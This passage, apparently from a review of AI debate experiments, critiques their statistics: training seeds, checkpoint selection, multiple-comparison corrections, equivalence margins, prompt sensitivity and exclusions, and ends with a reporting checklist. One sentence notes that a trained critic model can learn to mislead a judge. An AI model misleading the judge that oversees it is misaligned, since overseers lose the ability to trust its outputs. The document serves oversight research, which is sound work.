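Two training runs with the same settings can end at different accuracies, because a random seed determines the order of the problems and the text the model generates. Suppose accuracy has a standard deviation of 2 points across runs. With one run per method, the difference between two methods has a standard error of about 2.8 points, even if the researchers test both models on a million questions. Reliably detecting a true 2-point gain would take about 16 runs per method.

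The single-seed curves from Wells and colleagues can show that a critic is able to learn to mislead a judge, since one clear example is enough. They are much weaker evidence of which of two kinds of training is better when the final accuracies are close. Kenton and colleagues pooled several experiments for each method and put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.87%, which is strong evidence of a gain, even though the gain is only 2 points.

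Choosing the checkpoint (a saved copy of the model from partway through training) with the highest test score biases that score upward. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 72%, and researchers test each on a different set of 500 questions. The highest score will be almost 76% on average. Testing every checkpoint on the same questions reduces the bias, because chance then affects their scores in mostly the same way, but doesn't remove it.

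This could slightly favour debate in the Gemini experiments. Accuracy held up only with a critic, so debate had more checkpoints that could score high by luck. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the checkpoint on one set of questions and reporting its accuracy on another. They can also report accuracy at a step they fixed in advance, which better matches the situation of a developer who has no answer key.

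### Testing many things at once

If a researcher runs 20 independent tests and debate has no effect in any of them, there is a 64% chance that at least one will have a *p*-value below 0.05. The Holm correction limits this risk. It multiplies the smallest *p*-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, and stops at the first result above 0.05.

The five pairings tested by Elasky and colleagues had *p*-values of less than 0.001, less than 0.001, 0.003, 0.23 and 0.93. Correction raises the third, for the Claude pairing, to 0.003 × 3 = 0.009 and the fourth to 0.23 × 2 = 0.46, so the three gains remain significant. But the paper contains about 30 comparisons, and the researchers corrected within groups of related tests, not across all of them. Multiplying the Claude pairing's 0.003 by 30 would give 0.09. That is probably too strict, since most of the 30 were follow-up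 checks rather than extra chances to find a gain from debate. Still, with so many comparisons, an isolated result from the follow-up checks deserves less trust.

Correcting for multiple tests also makes real effects easier to miss. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, among people who began with a false general belief, debate moved 13 from wrong to right and 2 from right to wrong. An exact test on those 15 changes gives *p* = 0.007, but the published value, corrected for the many other tests in the study, is 0.163. The correction is reasonable protection against false alarms, but the higher value does not show that debate had no effect on this group.

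### Significant after debate, but not after consultancy

Carro and colleagues report a significant rise in people's accuracy after debate, from 41.3% to 57.6% (*p* = 0.028 after correction), and no significant change after consultancy, from 51.3% to 48.8% (*p* = 1.0). Neither test compares the two formats. If, for example, one treatment raised accuracy by 10 points, give or take 9, and another raised it by 8, give or take 9, only the first gain would be significant, but the difference between them would be 2 points, give or take 13.

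With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, a direct comparison of debate and consultancy found no significant difference in final accuracy. The paper reports no such test for human judges, but the published counts are enough for a rough one.

| What is compared | Debate's lead over consultancy | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Change in accuracy | 18.8 points | 2 to 36 |
| Final accuracy | 8.9 points | −6 to 24 |
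| Final accuracy, adjusted for first answers | 13.8 points | 0.3 to 27 |

The comparisons give different results because the debate group's accuracy started 10 points lower. More of its members had a wrong answer to correct, so comparing changes tends to make debate look better, while comparing final accuracy doesn't account for the lower start. The adjusted figure estimates the result if half the people in each format had started with the right answer. Debate would then have ended at about 62% accuracy and consultancy at about 49%.

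None of these intervals is corrected for multiple comparisons, and the adjusted one barely excludes zero. The data favour debate over consultancy, but not conclusively. The two groups may also have differed in ways that no significance test can detect. Average pay was £16.93 an hour for debate and £11.48 for consultancy, because the researchers changed it during the study.

Carro and colleagues calculated in advance that they needed 200 people across all five experiments. They chose that number to test whether the effect of the format depends on a person's prior belief, not to test final accuracy, and they assumed a medium-sized effect. With 92 people in debate and 80 in consultancy, a test of final accuracy has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference is at least about 21 points.

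### When is "no difference" a finding?

When a test finds no significant difference, the effect may be tiny or the experiment may have been too small to detect it. To address this, Elasky and colleagues ran a power analysis on the two pairings in which debate didn't beat consultancy. The smallest gain they could detect with 80% power was about 3.3 points of macro-F1 for gpt-oss and 4.6 for the small Qwen models. They therefore conclude only that any gain from debate was no larger than about 3 to 5 points. Once the results are in, the confidence interval is more informative than the power, and for these pairings it excludes gains above 3.7 and 3.1 points respectively.

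The paper's power analysis doesn't cover rebuttals, although one of the paper's main results is that rebuttals made no measurable difference. To support a claim like that, researchers should first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. They can then claim that two formats are equivalent if the whole interval for the difference lies inside the margin.

Suppose a change in accuracy of less than 3 points is too small to justify the later speeches. On the three programming pairings, the approximate intervals for the effect of those speeches are −2.0 to 0.4, −0.5 to 2.7 and −2.1 to 2.5 points. All three intervals lie within 3 points of zero, though none lies within 1 point. By the 3-point standard, there is good evidence that the later speeches don't matter much for these models and problems.

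The evidence from the grid puzzles is weaker. For the Claude pairing, the interval runs from −3.6 to 5.2 points, so the later speeches could have reduced accuracy, or raised it by more than the critic's opening lowers it in some pairings. For Gemini, only one verdict in 120 changed, but an exact calculation shows that the true share of changing verdicts could be as high as 4.6%.

Kenton and colleagues report that a rebuttal gave no advantage with their standard judge, but they base this on preliminary runs and state no margin. Their finding is only a reason not to expect a large benefit. Arcadia Alignment is more careful about its own null result on stronger critics, writing that it can't tell from its results whether optimising the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

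### Prompts can matter more than sampling error

The 14.0-point gain for the large Qwen pairing came from a judge prompt with detailed instructions on checking programs. Elasky and colleagues also tried a simpler prompt and a larger judge. The table gives debate's macro-F1 lead over consultancy in each case, with 95% intervals.

| Judge | Original prompt | Simpler prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points (10.5 to 17.8) | 7.3 points (4.5 to 10.3) |
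| Qwen3.5-122B | 3.3 points (0.8 to 5.8) | 1.9 points (−0.5 to 4.4) |

With the smaller judge, the two intervals do not overlap. Both are correct estimates for similar problems with the same prompt, but neither accounts for the choice of prompt. The lead shrank because scores after consultancy rose, and Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 points as the more robust estimate for this pairing.

With the gpt-oss judge, the simpler prompt lowered the score in every format, by 2.4 to 6.9 points, so it isn't better in general. Debate still showed no significant gain. Elasky and colleagues didn't repeat the grid experiments or the small Qwen pairing with the simpler prompt, so two of their three main gains were measured with only one judge prompt. Arcadia Alignment likewise didn't vary its debaters' prompts.

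Prompt tuning can unintentionally bias a comparison. If researchers try ten prompts for debate and two for the baseline, and keep the best of each, debate has more chances both to improve and to score well by luck. The uneven prompt tuning that Wells and colleagues acknowledge could have had this effect. A fairer procedure gives each format the same number of attempts on practice questions, then runs the chosen prompts once on new ones. Running several reasonable prompts and reporting the spread of scores would be better still, because a developer who uses debate later will write a different prompt.

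### Questions and people left out

Elasky and colleagues started with 1,000 programming problems and dropped 24 because of timeouts. For each pairing, they compared formats only on problems that had a valid result in every format, so no format could benefit from its hardest problems crashing. The 24 exclusions are too few to overturn the main result. Even if debate had been wrong and consultancy right on all of them, the large Qwen pairing's gain in accuracy would still be about 5 points.

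Exclusions are more worrying when they are common or depend on the format. With the simpler prompt, the software couldn't read 13% of the gpt-oss judge's verdicts after debate, compared with less than 1% under the original prompt. Some of the fall in the judge's score may therefore reflect bad formatting rather than bad judgement. Researchers can show how much this matters by calculating the result twice, once without the unreadable verdicts and once counting them as wrong.

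Carro and colleagues recruited about 690 people and kept 507. They removed some for failing an attention check or finishing too quickly, and others at random to balance the number of people with true and false general beliefs. Random removal only shrinks the sample, but the attention check could bias the comparison because people took it after reading the debate or consultancy. If one format was more tiring, more of its careless readers may have failed the check, which would make the remaining readers look like better judges.

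Choosing questions by an earlier score can also mislead. Arcadia Alignment first picked questions on which its proposer had scored below 60%, and some of those low scores will have been bad luck. The team then repeated the analysis on 30 questions picked at random from those the model got right only some of the time. The general pattern held, although the rebuttal helped more on the grid puzzles.

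### A reporting checklist

- Give the number of distinct questions, and the numbers of transcripts, judges and training runs, as well as the total number of verdicts.
- Report the difference between debate and the baseline with a 95% interval, using paired data where possible and keeping related verdicts together.
- State the smallest difference the experiment could reliably detect. Before claiming that there is no difference, name the margin and say when it was chosen.
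- List every comparison, including the ones that found nothing, and say which of them the correction covers.
- Show results under more than one prompt, and say how many prompts each format had during tuning.
- Train with several seeds, and choose checkpoints on questions that play no part in the final score.
- Count exclusions and unreadable verdicts separately for each format, and show the result with them counted as wrong.
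- Publish the verdict on every question, so that other people can run the comparisons the authors left out.
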